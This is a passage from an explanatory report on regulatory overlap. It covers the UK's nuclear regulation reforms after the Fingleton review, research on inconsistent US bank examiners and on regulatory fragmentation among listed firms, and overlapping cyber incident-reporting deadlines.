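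Companies that argue with the regulator can win. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility by pressing for earthquake protections proportionate to the risk. But winning can take a long time. Hitachi-GE wanted approval for a reactor with its spent-fuel pool high in the building, as is normal for the type. Some ONR inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a very different reactor, limits lifts to 30 centimetres. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp, and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design.

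The radiation target for people living near a nuclear site shows how a guide for inspectors can become work for operators. ONR starts from an HSE guideline that a risk of death of one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. It then assumes that radiation causes harm in proportion to the dose, however small, and that each sievert adds 5% to a person's chance of a fatal cancer. The dose that matches the acceptable risk is therefore

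0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The legal limit for public exposure from nuclear work is 1 millisievert a year. Defenders of the dose target point out that it is a guide for inspectors, not a limit, and marks the point where they should stop pressing for improvements because their time would be better spent elsewhere. Fingleton replies that inspectors and operators treat it as something to achieve, so companies spend money on reductions too small to matter. ONR's predecessor, a division of HSE, lowered the dose targets in 2006 to reflect falling average doses in the industry, although estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed significantly.

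This argument applies to doses from normal operation. Fingleton accepts that some of ONR's other targets reflect the possibility of a large accident. Hinkley's neighbours would reasonably care much more about that than about a fraction of the radiation dose from a flight.

Fingleton's most important claim about safety concerns the safety case, the document in which an operator explains what could go wrong and why its precautions are good enough. He found that operators increasingly wrote these documents to get past regulators, often with consultants' help, and that approvals for a project could require tens of thousands of pages. He also found that excessive technical review had diverted attention from other critical issues, and that some safety cases were so long and technical that people might no longer see the main dangers. Vincent and colleagues feared that compliance work would displace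 improvement work in hospitals in the same way. But Fingleton did not report how many hours engineers spend on paperwork or show that plants with longer safety cases have more incidents. His evidence that the paperwork reduces safety is much weaker than his evidence on cost and delay.

### One body to decide

Fingleton wanted a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to make the final decision on large or disputed matters across safety, security, the environment, planning and defence. It would have five full-time members, with the chief nuclear inspector, who runs ONR, as chair. The existing regulators would keep their staff and continue their daily work, and ONR would still handle enforcement at operating plants. The Commission could settle a deadlock between regulators, such as ONR and the Environment Agency, or tell them how to handle an application in progress.

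This would need a new law, so he proposed that regulators appoint a lead for each major project straight away, with ONR as the default. He also wanted to merge ONR with the defence regulator and have as few regulators as possible for each type of hazard.

Fingleton's main British precedent is a group at Sellafield, the large nuclear site in Cumbria where old ponds and silos hold dangerous waste. Since 2014, senior people from ONR, the Environment Agency, the site operator, the energy department and two other public bodies have met every quarter to remove obstacles to the clean-up. He credits the group with speeding up work such as removing canned fuel from an old storage pond, which would mean that better coordination reduced a hazard as well as costs.

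But the Sellafield group is weak evidence for a lead regulator, because its members agreed without giving any one of them authority over the rest. Fingleton says the approach has worked less well at other sites, perhaps because they lacked such an urgent problem. At a new power station, ONR may care most about the reactor and the Environment Agency about the river, and meeting won't remove that difference in priorities.

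A body that can overrule the regulators solves this but somewhat reduces their independence. The Environment Agency's objection is most useful when ONR hasn't thought of it, and an ONR chief who chairs the body may be less inclined to agree with it. To address part of this problem, Fingleton proposed that a deputy preside in cases of conflict and that the Commission be able to take evidence in public. He also reported that some people opposed moving the regulation of radioactive substances from the Environment Agency to ONR, saying that overlap there caused less trouble than elsewhere and that the rest of the agency would lose its familiarity with nuclear sites. As in the dispute over merging HSSIB into the hospital regulator, simplifying the structure can remove an outside view.

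### Replies and progress

ONR supported the reforms. Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, called ONR "an enabling regulator" in a statement carried by Business News Wales' *Plan to Overhaul Nuclear System 'Will Speed up Building'*, and promised to keep protecting workers and the public. The Environment Agency also backed the aim of faster, more proportionate regulation, but warned that it would need enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Prospect, a union whose members include regulators' staff, complained in *Time to stop talking and start acting* that the government was pressing regulators to help the economy grow without paying enough to attract and keep good people.

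A regulator's enthusiasm isn't necessarily reassuring. In November 2025 Starmer told the regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping their individual decisions independent. *Fingleton Review Comment*, from the think tank Policy Exchange, criticised that passage. The government also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, the climate and national security. These are legitimate public aims, and new reactors can replace gas plants only if they open. But an inspector who thinks a reactor should stay shut may find it harder to say so if ministers judge the regulator by how quickly it grants approvals.

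Environmental groups objected to the priorities behind the review. According to Fingleton, several told the taskforce that protecting nature should come before cost, and that developers should avoid protected areas instead of paying for damage afterwards. Others thought the present system worked well, and blamed high costs on developers who hadn't planned enough for protecting wildlife. Fingleton proposed letting developers pay a large fixed sum into a nature fund in place of site-by-site assessments. This could pay for more conservation than an elaborate fish deterrent does, but nobody would assess a project's damage to nature before it went ahead.

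The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which opposes nuclear power as well as nuclear weapons, rejected the reforms altogether. Its general secretary argued in Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026) that cutting regulations would make the industry more dangerous, citing Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Those accidents are good reasons for strict nuclear regulation, but we can't judge from them whether a second asbestos licence at Winfrith helped.

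The government accepted all 47 recommendations, at least in principle, and published its plan, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), in March 2026. It promised to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 if parliamentary time allowed. Under the plan, ONR acts as lead regulator on large projects that involve several regulators. It is the single point of contact for companies, which should spare them from relaying messages between regulators, but it gains no power to overrule the others. The planned Commission would have that power where regulators can't agree.

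The heads of the regulators had already met in London to discuss how the arrangement would work, according to *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). They hoped to have the Commission fully working by summer 2028. By September the arrangement covered six regulatory bodies, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). These bodies had chosen priority projects, but ONR acknowledged in the article that they still had to show practical benefits on them. World Nuclear News reported that ONR had also issued new guidance meant to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate.

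Other parts moved more slowly. The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in the King's Speech in May (Stephenson Harwood, *King’s Speech*, 2026). In June the energy minister, Michael Shanks, was asked whether the bill would arrive before the summer recess, and said only that it would come when parliamentary time allowed (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026). The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

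ONR consulted on new safety assessment principles over the summer and expected to publish the final version in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for* (nuclear-news, 2026). *Ministry of Defence begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations* (UA.News) reported that the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, told the Commons his ministry had started implementing the Fingleton Review's recommendations before the necessary changes in the law. In late November the official target was still the end of 2027, according to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026).

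By then the new arrangements had produced mostly meetings, plans and guidance. To find out whether they improve safety work, ONR could record how many hours engineers spend on each regulator's demands before and after the change, and whether operators fix known faults sooner. Faster approvals alone would not be enough evidence, since regulators could speed them up by dropping either requests for useless documents or difficult questions.

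## Banks and other US firms: statistical evidence on multiple regulators

Britain's nuclear reforms began without the baseline measurements needed to show whether they improved safety work. American researchers have had better data on multiple regulators, drawn from bank examinations and the official publications of federal agencies. The strongest statistics on the subject come from two of their studies, one on the financial soundness of banks and the other on the costs and growth of listed companies. Neither study measures accidents or injuries.

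### Two examiners taking turns

An American bank can choose a national or a state charter, its licence to operate. A state-chartered bank answers to the state's banking department and to a federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Riegle Act of 1994 let an acceptable state examination replace a federal one, a form of equivalence meant to spare these banks from facing both in the same year. Federal and state examiners now take turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller ones.

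Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to test whether the two kinds of examiner apply the same rules in the same way. Examiners check a bank's loans and documents, meet its managers and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and block a merger.

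Comparing regulators is normally difficult because banks can choose between them. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to a different federal regulator by changing its charter. An official inquiry linked the move to the previous regulator's closer scrutiny of property appraisals. If banks with something to hide prefer lenient regulators, a difference in ratings could reflect differences between the banks as much as differences between the examiners.

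Under the rotation, federal and state examiners take turns on a set schedule, so there is no reason for a bank to be regularly in worse condition when the federal team arrives. The researchers could therefore compare each bank with itself under federal and then state examiners. They also adjusted for changes that affected all banks in the same quarter. Their main sample contained 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. The rotation includes only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination and excludes the largest, so the results describe fairly healthy, mostly small banks.

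### How much stricter federal examiners were

Federal examiners gave the same bank ratings about 0.1 points worse on average, on a five-point scale. Because ratings rarely change, that difference is about a third of the typical variation (standard deviation) in one bank's rating over time. Federal examiners were stricter on all six components, most of all on management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

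Agarwal and colleagues say in their summary that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The ratio from their overall counts is a little lower, at 1.6, with 3,665 federal downgrades and 2,281 state downgrades. It was 2.7 for the Federal Reserve and 1.5 for the FDIC. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the point at which a bank becomes a real concern, the ratio was 2.2. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

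An imaginary bank, for example, has $150 million in assets, including $100 million in loans. The FDIC and the state take turns examining it, with one examination every 18 months. In January 2002 the FDIC's examiners decide that managers have been slow to admit that some property loans are going bad, and lower the bank's rating from 1 to 2. The bank sets aside money for the losses, which reduces its profit. In July 2003 the state's examiners accept the managers' explanation and restore the rating to 1. The FDIC lowers it again in January 2005, and the state raises it in July 2006.

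Few real banks followed this pattern exactly. For every 100 banks, the first federal examination produced about seven more downgrades than upgrades, and the next state examination produced about five more upgrades than downgrades.

Banks' accounts also changed slightly depending on which regulator examined them. The table compares the period after a federal examination with the period after a state one.

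| Measure | Average | Difference after a federal examination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 16.09% | +0.07 |
| Loans at least 30 days late | 2.66% | +0.04 |
| Loans at least 90 days late | 1.16% | +0.04 |
| Profit, as a share of assets | 0.96% | −0.02 |
| Growth in lending | 2.96% | −0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The two rows on late loans also include loans on which the bank has stopped counting interest as income. The imaginary bank would have about $38,000 more in seriously late loans (third row), on top of roughly $1.16 million. These loans had probably gone bad already, and the federal examiners made the bank report them. Capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors do, rose a little, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Lending did not clearly change, which suggests that stricter examinations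 did not stop banks from making loans, at least in the short run.

Banks' expenses, profits and reported bad loans had already started to adjust in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. The coal mine operator in GAO's survey similarly treated the walls to suit whichever inspector was coming, but reporting bad loans early is useful whatever the bank's motive. If banks prepared specially for federal examiners, the true difference in strictness between federal and state examiners is larger than the difference in ratings. The difference in ratings could also be too large, because federal examiners might have marked a bank down in advance if they expected the state to be lenient next time.

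### Why state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations: that state examiners wanted to protect the local economy, that they lacked money or skill, and that banks had corrupted them.

The local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider, and slower growth in house prices widened it by about 20%. A bad rating can lead to a closure or a takeover by a bank from another state, which could cost local jobs and loans. State officials have good reason to worry about this in a recession, which is also when weak banks most need intervention.

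Skill seems to have mattered too. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard, though the evidence for both is statistically weak. Budget size and the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. The researchers also collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and found that states were more lenient where fewer examiners later moved to jobs in finance. They took such moves as a sign of ability. The result also counts against the "revolving door" theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

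The evidence on corruption is less settled. Convictions of state officials and rankings of states' integrity did not predict leniency, but state examiners were especially lenient with large banks, which pay them higher fees. Large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this finding fits all three explanations. An earlier version of the study, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), concluded that banks' influence over their regulators could explain some of the differences between states, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption.

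State supervisors had an interest in the outcome, and so did some of the researchers. When the state supervisors' professional association commented on the study (CSBS, 2012), two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks, so their employer was part of one side of the comparison. This is a reason to read the researchers' interpretation carefully, but the calendar and the recorded ratings leave little room for bias in the main result.

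### Whether the leniency did damage

A difference in ratings doesn't show whether state examiners were too lenient or federal examiners too harsh. To judge this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the gap with what happened to banks. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of the government's rescue money after the financial crisis, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at larger discounts. This fits the idea that leniency delayed action until it was more expensive, but a badly run local economy could also produce both lenient examiners and failing banks. When they put all their measures into one calculation, the link with failures disappeared, though the link with problem banks (those rated 4 or 5) remained.

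The researchers also followed individual banks. A bank was more likely to become a problem bank later if federal examiners had been harsher on it than state examiners in the past. A one-standard-deviation increase in this past gap raised the likelihood by 40%, after adjusting for the bank's earlier ratings. But the outcome is itself a rating, so the test partly uses examiners' old opinions to predict their new ones. Actual failures would be better evidence, but too few banks failed to test this.

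The start of the rotation is the comparison most relevant to overlap, because many banks had previously faced both federal and state oversight in every period. The researchers compared about 1,000 banks in the two years before and after their first rotation, using similar banks with national charters, or savings institutions, as a control group. Relative to that group, ratings improved by about 0.08 points once the examiners began taking turns. Banks' expenses fell relative to revenue, which the researchers attribute to less red tape. Reported late loans also fell, by more than expected from the rotation study's estimates.

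Agarwal and colleagues think the lower share of late loans reflects more lenient supervision rather than healthier banks, because the stricter examiner now came half as often. They assume that the stricter standard had prevailed when both examiners were involved, which they consider plausible but did not observe directly. If they are right, the reform reduced duplication but made banks somewhat less sound. A rule that treats two examinations as equivalent works best when they are equally demanding, and here one examiner was stricter.

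The researchers doubt that the rotation can be defended as a way to save money by putting a quick state check between thorough federal ones, because a quick check should not reverse a thorough one and because state examiners were most lenient when local conditions were worst. The results also differ from Sagan's account of overseers who relax because someone else is watching. The gap between state and federal examiners varied with unemployment and examiner quality, which suggests that states had different priorities and less skill. The study does not show that abolishing state supervision would help, and the researchers say that their findings can't directly settle whether a banking system should have competing regulators.

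Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) wrote in a 2013 summary of their study that inconsistency makes regulation less effective. In the journal version, they softened this main conclusion to say that inconsistency "may" do so, which fits the evidence better.

### Measuring how many agencies a company faces

The bank study compares two examiners who do the same job. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) studied how fragmentation, their term for several federal agencies regulating the same topic, affects listed companies in every industry.

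They measured it from the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, in which agencies publish rules, proposals and notices such as hearings and enforcement actions. Software sorted the text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. The researchers then worked out what share of the words on each topic each agency had written in a given year. If those shares are s1, s2 and so on, the topic's fragmentation is

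1 − (s1² + s2² + …)

A topic that only one agency writes about scores 0. If one agency writes 75% of the words and another writes 25%, the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.375. If ten agencies write equal shares, the score is 0.9.

To find which topics matter to a company, the researchers ran the same software on its annual report. The company's score is the average fragmentation of its topics, weighted by each topic's share of the report. If 60% of a report is about the first topic above and 40% is about the second, the company scores 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.585. Real companies mostly scored higher and closer together. The bank Wells Fargo was among the highest at 0.87, and the hospital company HCA was among the lowest at 0.73.

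The measure passed one check and partly failed another. Companies with higher scores were named in documents from a wider range of agencies, but they did not clearly mention a wider range in their own reports, except in finance.

### Costs, growth and new competitors

Companies did worse in the year after their regulatory fragmentation rose. An increase of one standard deviation went with extra overhead costs of about 1% of assets, or roughly $1 million for a company with $100 million in assets. Productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment) fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation, and profitability fell by about 5% of a standard deviation. Sales grew 4.2% more slowly and assets 5.7% more slowly. Companies also hired more people, perhaps to deal with the extra requirements.

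Fewer competitors entered these markets. The same increase in fragmentation was associated with 0.67 fewer new stock market listings among companies with similar products, and with 8.6% more of the existing competitors leaving the market. According to the 2026 summary of the published article, also by Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, small companies in particular became more likely to leave. A large company can spread the cost of complying with six agencies' rules over more sales.

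These results support a causal claim less strongly than the bank rotation does, because agencies were not assigned to topics on a fixed schedule. Several agencies may start writing about a topic because the companies involved are already heading for trouble, as probably happened when fragmentation jumped between 2008 and 2010. The researchers compared companies within the same industry and year, and followed each one over time. They also allowed for the amount of regulation, excluded companies whose business had changed a lot, and matched companies with regulatory topics at random 1,000 times to see whether chance could produce their results. They wanted to study sudden changes in fragmentation too, but found none that were large enough and affected enough companies.

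### Is inconsistency worse than repetition?

Agencies can burden a company by asking for the same thing twice or by asking for different things. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of two agencies that both want pollution records, one in metric units and the other in imperial. A company can satisfy both, so the requirements don't conflict in GAO's strict sense. English hospitals described a similar burden in rearranging their infection figures for each new body.

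To separate the burden of inconsistency from that of redundancy, the researchers used documents that agencies had written jointly, assuming that these contain few inconsistencies. Only about a fifth of documents were joint. Fragmentation had a weaker effect on nearly every outcome for companies whose reports mostly concerned topics with joint documents. The researchers concluded that inconsistency matters more than redundancy.

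The figures support a more modest conclusion. The estimated effect on overhead costs was 0.545 in general and 0.432 for companies dealing with jointly regulated topics, so coordination removed only about a fifth of it. If joint documents removed all inconsistency, the other four-fifths would come from repetition and other causes. But agencies also wrote separate documents on the same topics, so some inconsistency probably remained, and the test can't show precisely how much of the cost came from each cause. It does suggest that agencies can reduce the burden by writing rules together, while each keeps its role.

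### What the company study can miss

The Federal Register covers only federal agencies, so the scores exclude the state examiners in the bank study, INPO (the nuclear industry's own inspector) and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. HCA's low score probably reflects how much of a hospital company's report concerns health insurance and Medicare payments, a topic that one agency dominates, so it isn't evidence that few people inspect its wards.

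Counting words also gives a long notice about a minor matter more weight than a short rule that forces a factory to rebuild its ventilation. Two agencies can write about the same topic but deal with different dangers, as when one regulates a hospital's waste and another its treatments. The measure also misses gaps, because a danger that no agency writes about, such as the wooden bins at West, adds nothing to a company's score. And a single dominant regulator can still pay too little attention to a topic. Aircraft inspection was among the least fragmented topics, but also among those where the number of words fell most, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues saw as a possible warning sign in light of Boeing's recent disaster.

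The study's largest omission is that it doesn't measure any benefit to the public. If two agencies together make a chemical company hire more safety engineers, its overheads rise and its measured productivity falls, whether or not fewer workers get hurt. Slower growth could likewise mean that a company has dropped a dangerous product. Companies whose regulation was more fragmented also spent less on lobbying, which may be good for the public. The researchers suggest that a company gains less from lobbying when it isn't clear which agency to influence. They also say that their findings don't settle whether federal regulation works.

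Some fragmentation may nevertheless exist for the agencies' own benefit. The 2026 summary reports that federal employees were more likely to win promotion when their agency became more active, particularly on topics outside its core expertise. This gives officials a reason to expand into another agency's area even if that agency doesn't need help.

Later research has applied the measure to other business outcomes. One study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, found that fragmentation deters takeovers. Researchers could also use the measure to study physical harm, by matching the scores that Kalmenovitz and colleagues have published for each company and year with the injury records that OSHA collects from employers.

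## Cybersecurity: many incident-reporting rules and the time they take

State and federal regulators take turns examining many American banks, but after a computer intrusion a bank may have to notify several authorities in the same week. The authorities use different definitions, deadlines and forms for the same event, and the reports are due while the bank's security staff are still trying to get the intruder out. Incident reporting is therefore a good place to check whether compliance work takes people away from preventing harm.

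### The first hours after an intrusion

Suppose intruders use a stolen password to enter a company's network and release ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner can't use them without paying. Security staff first try to contain the attack by disconnecting infected machines, shutting off the stolen account and blocking other ways back in. They also copy the affected disks before wiping them, because the copies may be the only record of what the intruders did.

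Working out what happened usually takes much longer. Staff need to find out how the intruders got in, how long they have been inside and whether they took data as well as locking it. In the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, the intruders had access to sensitive personal data nine days before they released the ransomware, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024). Investigators therefore needed to look further back than the day of the attack.

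The company also has to restore its systems and decide whether to pay the ransom. On the first day it may have little reliable information to share, but some authorities want to hear from it almost immediately.

### One intrusion, several clocks

An imaginary bank has a New York charter and publicly traded shares. At 6 a.m. on Monday, employees find that ransomware has locked its customer payment system. At 9 a.m. the head of security concludes that the attack has seriously disrupted the bank's business. The bank pays a ransom at noon on Wednesday. On Thursday afternoon its executives and lawyers decide that the attack is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

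The table lists the main reports. The last two rows cover reports under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), whose reporting duties had not taken effect by mid-November 2026. Those reports would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

| Who receives the report | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Due in this example |
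|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's federal regulator | The bank determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its business or is likely to | 36 hours | Tuesday, 9 p.m. |
| New York's financial regulator | The bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| New York's financial regulator | The bank pays a ransom | 24 hours | Thursday, noon |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The bank determines that the incident is material | Four business days | The following Wednesday |
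| CISA (not yet in force) | The bank reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Thursday, 6 a.m. |
| CISA (not yet in force) | The bank pays a ransom | 24 hours | Thursday, noon |

The bank generally also has to send the Treasury a suspicious activity report within weeks. If the intruders took customers' data, state laws require the bank to tell the customers and often state officials.

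These reports have different purposes. The federal bank regulators want early warning of trouble that might spread to other banks, and their rule prescribes no form, so an email or a phone call is enough. In its public SEC filing, the company tells investors what the attack may cost them. CISA would want technical details, such as which weakness the intruders used, so that it could warn other companies. Counting reports therefore exaggerates the duplication, since a phone call takes minutes and a technical account may take days.

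The time limit for each report starts with a different judgement, so counting the forms understates the work. Someone has to decide whether the disruption is serious, whether the incident meets New York's definition and whether investors would care. The lawyers who make these decisions need facts from the same few people who are repairing the system.

The bank can meet all of the deadlines, so they don't conflict in the strict sense that GAO used in 1981. The SEC's requirement comes closest to a conflict, because announcing an intrusion could help intruders who are still in the bank's systems. The SEC reduced this danger by letting companies leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper the response, and by allowing a delay if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

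### Counting the rules

When Congress passed CIRCIA, it told DHS to lead a council of federal agencies to find and reduce duplicate reporting requirements. In 2023 the council counted 45 requirements in force at 22 agencies and seven more on the way, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the council, called the rules "too much of a patchwork" in an interview published in Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023).

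GAO's 2024 report summarised the differences DHS had found between incident-reporting rules. Some rules apply to a "substantial loss" and others to a "disruption" or a "serious impact", and some cover incidents that a company is still investigating. Some agencies want a report immediately, while others will wait until the end of the calendar year. Depending on the agency, companies submit reports through web portals, file transfers or emails. A company may have to describe the same facts several times.

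GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a newer and broader count, found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, of which 48 require incident reports. The rise from 45 to 48 doesn't show that the number of rules grew, because GAO searched the federal code by keyword and mostly counted each part of the code as one regulation. GAO also said that its classifications required judgement and that another team might not reproduce them exactly.

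No company faces all 48 rules. Financial services has the most, with 15 from eight agencies, but several of those apply to specialised businesses such as futures exchanges. The National Credit Union Administration's *Cyber Incident Notification Requirements for Federally Insured Credit Unions*, for example, gives credit unions 72 hours to report an incident and doesn't apply to banks. GAO called regulations "potentially duplicative" when they required the same type of report. This is a reasonable way to find possible duplication, but it doesn't establish how much any company experiences.

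Incident reports may also be a small part of the total work. GAO found 52 regulations that require companies to submit security plans or other technical information, and 25 that require reviews, audits or assessments. A technology company that works for several federal departments may have to send each of them similar documents. These plans and audits take time even when a company goes years without a serious intrusion, as it can.

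### How much time compliance takes

In August 2023 the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, asked the public about overlapping rules. ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) reports 86 responses, totalling more than 2,000 pages, from 11 of the 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure. The respondents represented over 15,000 businesses, states and other organisations because many were associations speaking for their members, including one that spoke for the whole chemical industry.

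The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, said that many heads of security in finance reported spending "30 to upwards of 50 percent" of their time on regulatory compliance. The engineers who work under them may spend much less, since dealing with regulators is part of a security head's job. The figure also covers every kind of compliance, so the share that goes to incident reports is unknown.

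We cannot tell how much of the time spent on compliance simpler rules would free. Suppose a bank's head of security works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them (40%) on compliance. If a quarter of that work repeats what the bank has already sent to another regulator, removing the repetition would save five hours a week, but if only a twentieth does, it would save one. The rest might be checks that the bank should make anyway.

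All these estimates come from regulated companies and their associations, which have an interest in lighter rules. The estimates may be right, but regulators should not treat 30 to 50% as a measurement. Some of these groups asked for more than consistency. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, for example, wanted Congress to override state and local cybersecurity rules. The Aerospace Industries Association said that its members did not want to reduce security and wanted simpler rules and less waste from repeated audits.

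Respondents also said that meeting several sets of rules for the same risk left companies with less to spend on security itself. ONCD listed harm to security among its key findings, but the finding summarises what respondents wrote, and ONCD said the summaries did not represent its own views. Participants in panels that GAO held later similarly said that reporting to several agencies limited the time they could spend responding to incidents or strengthening their defences.

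In the multitask model, this means that k is positive: compliance work makes improvement work more difficult. This is very plausible on the first day of an attack, when only a few people understand what is happening and an hour of their time is worth far more than usual. But k can also be negative. Staff have to find the weakness the intruders used before they can report it, and they need to find it anyway to close it. The first detailed report may therefore help them, but a fourth version probably won't.

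Simpler rules wouldn't necessarily make compliance more useful either, because a company could satisfy every regulator with one superficial document. Many respondents wanted regulators to build on a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. Verizon also supported the framework, but pointed out that merely using it doesn't guarantee any particular level of security, and that some companies' use of it may be "nascent and minimalistic".

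### Whether reporting improves security

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that one victim's report can protect others. Intruders breached the network of the software company SolarWinds as early as January 2019, and nearly 18,000 of its customers received a compromised update. DHS alerted federal agencies in December 2020. An earlier report from any one customer could have helped thousands of others. But the customer who reports gets little of that benefit and may suffer embarrassment or lawsuits, so companies will probably report too little if they have a choice. GAO noted in 2024 that the full impact of ransomware was probably unknown because reporting was generally voluntary.

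Some evidence suggests that compulsory disclosure reduces harm. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people whose personal data they had lost. A 2011 study by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these differences in timing to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by such breaches by about 6% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or customers who received the letters may have watched their accounts more carefully. Only the improvement in security would mean that the laws changed companies' safety work.

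In January 2023 CISA began a voluntary programme to find internet-connected systems with weaknesses that ransomware gangs are known to exploit, and to warn their owners. It sent 1,754 warnings to 1,248 organisations that year, and later scans suggested that owners had dealt with 852 vulnerabilities. The law that set up the programme prevented CISA from requiring anyone to act on a warning. The programme probably led to fewer than 852 fixes, because some owners would have acted anyway, and there was no comparison group to show how many. Still, the warnings gave security staff information they could use immediately, which a request for another form doesn't. Incident reports could improve such warnings by showing CISA which weaknesses intruders are using.

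The state laws show that disclosing a breach to the people affected can do some good, and CISA's programme suggests that companies respond to specific advice, but none of this evidence concerns the value of reporting an incident to one more authority. If a bank already informs its federal regulator, any safety benefit from also informing New York and CISA depends on what those authorities do with the information.

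### A common form, equivalence and a single reporting point

DHS recommended in 2023 that federal agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a model form wherever feasible. Agencies could adapt the definition to their own sectors, according to TechTarget. Industry groups have also drafted a format that governments worldwide could use (*Cyber Incident Reporting Framework*, from the Institute for Security and Technology and others). With a common form, the imaginary bank could write one account and send it to each agency. It would still have to track several deadlines unless the agencies also agreed on which event starts the reporting period.

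Equivalence would remove some of the reports. ONCD calls it reciprocity and gives the example of one regulator accepting another's finding that a company properly uses multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Under CIRCIA, a company could similarly skip reporting an incident to CISA if it had to give substantially similar information to another federal agency that had agreed to share it with CISA.

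The condition that the reports be similar matters, as it did when state and federal bank examinations replaced each other although one was stricter. A bank regulator can accept a phone call saying that payments are down, while CISA proposed to ask what weakness the intruders exploited and how the company responded. If the phone call counted as equivalent, CISA would lose the details it needs to warn others. But asking for those details within 36 hours would make the bank regulators' rule much more burdensome.

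A single reporting point is one website or office that receives a company's report and passes it to each authority entitled to it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed one for the European Union, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies would use it to file reports required by several EU laws, including those on personal data, essential services and the digital security of banks. The proposal would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to notify data-protection authorities of a breach, and would require them to do so only for breaches likely to put people at high risk.

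That second change shows the limits of a shared website. If five authorities keep their own definitions and questions, the company still fills in five forms on one site. It saves some time on logins and addresses, but its lawyers have to make the same judgements as before. A single reporting point also creates new risks. DHS observed that having several ways to report gives agencies alternatives if one system fails. A central store of fresh reports would also attract intruders, because some of the weaknesses described in it would not yet be fixed.

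The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) proposes reducing the early burden by splitting the report in two. Operators of essential services would send a short notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and the National Cyber Security Centre would learn of an incident at the same time as the regulator. The authorities would get an early warning, and operators would not have to explain an incident fully before they understand it.

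### The delayed American rule

CISA published its proposed CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Many commenters wanted a narrower rule, better aligned with existing ones. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of September 2026. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White*, 2026). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

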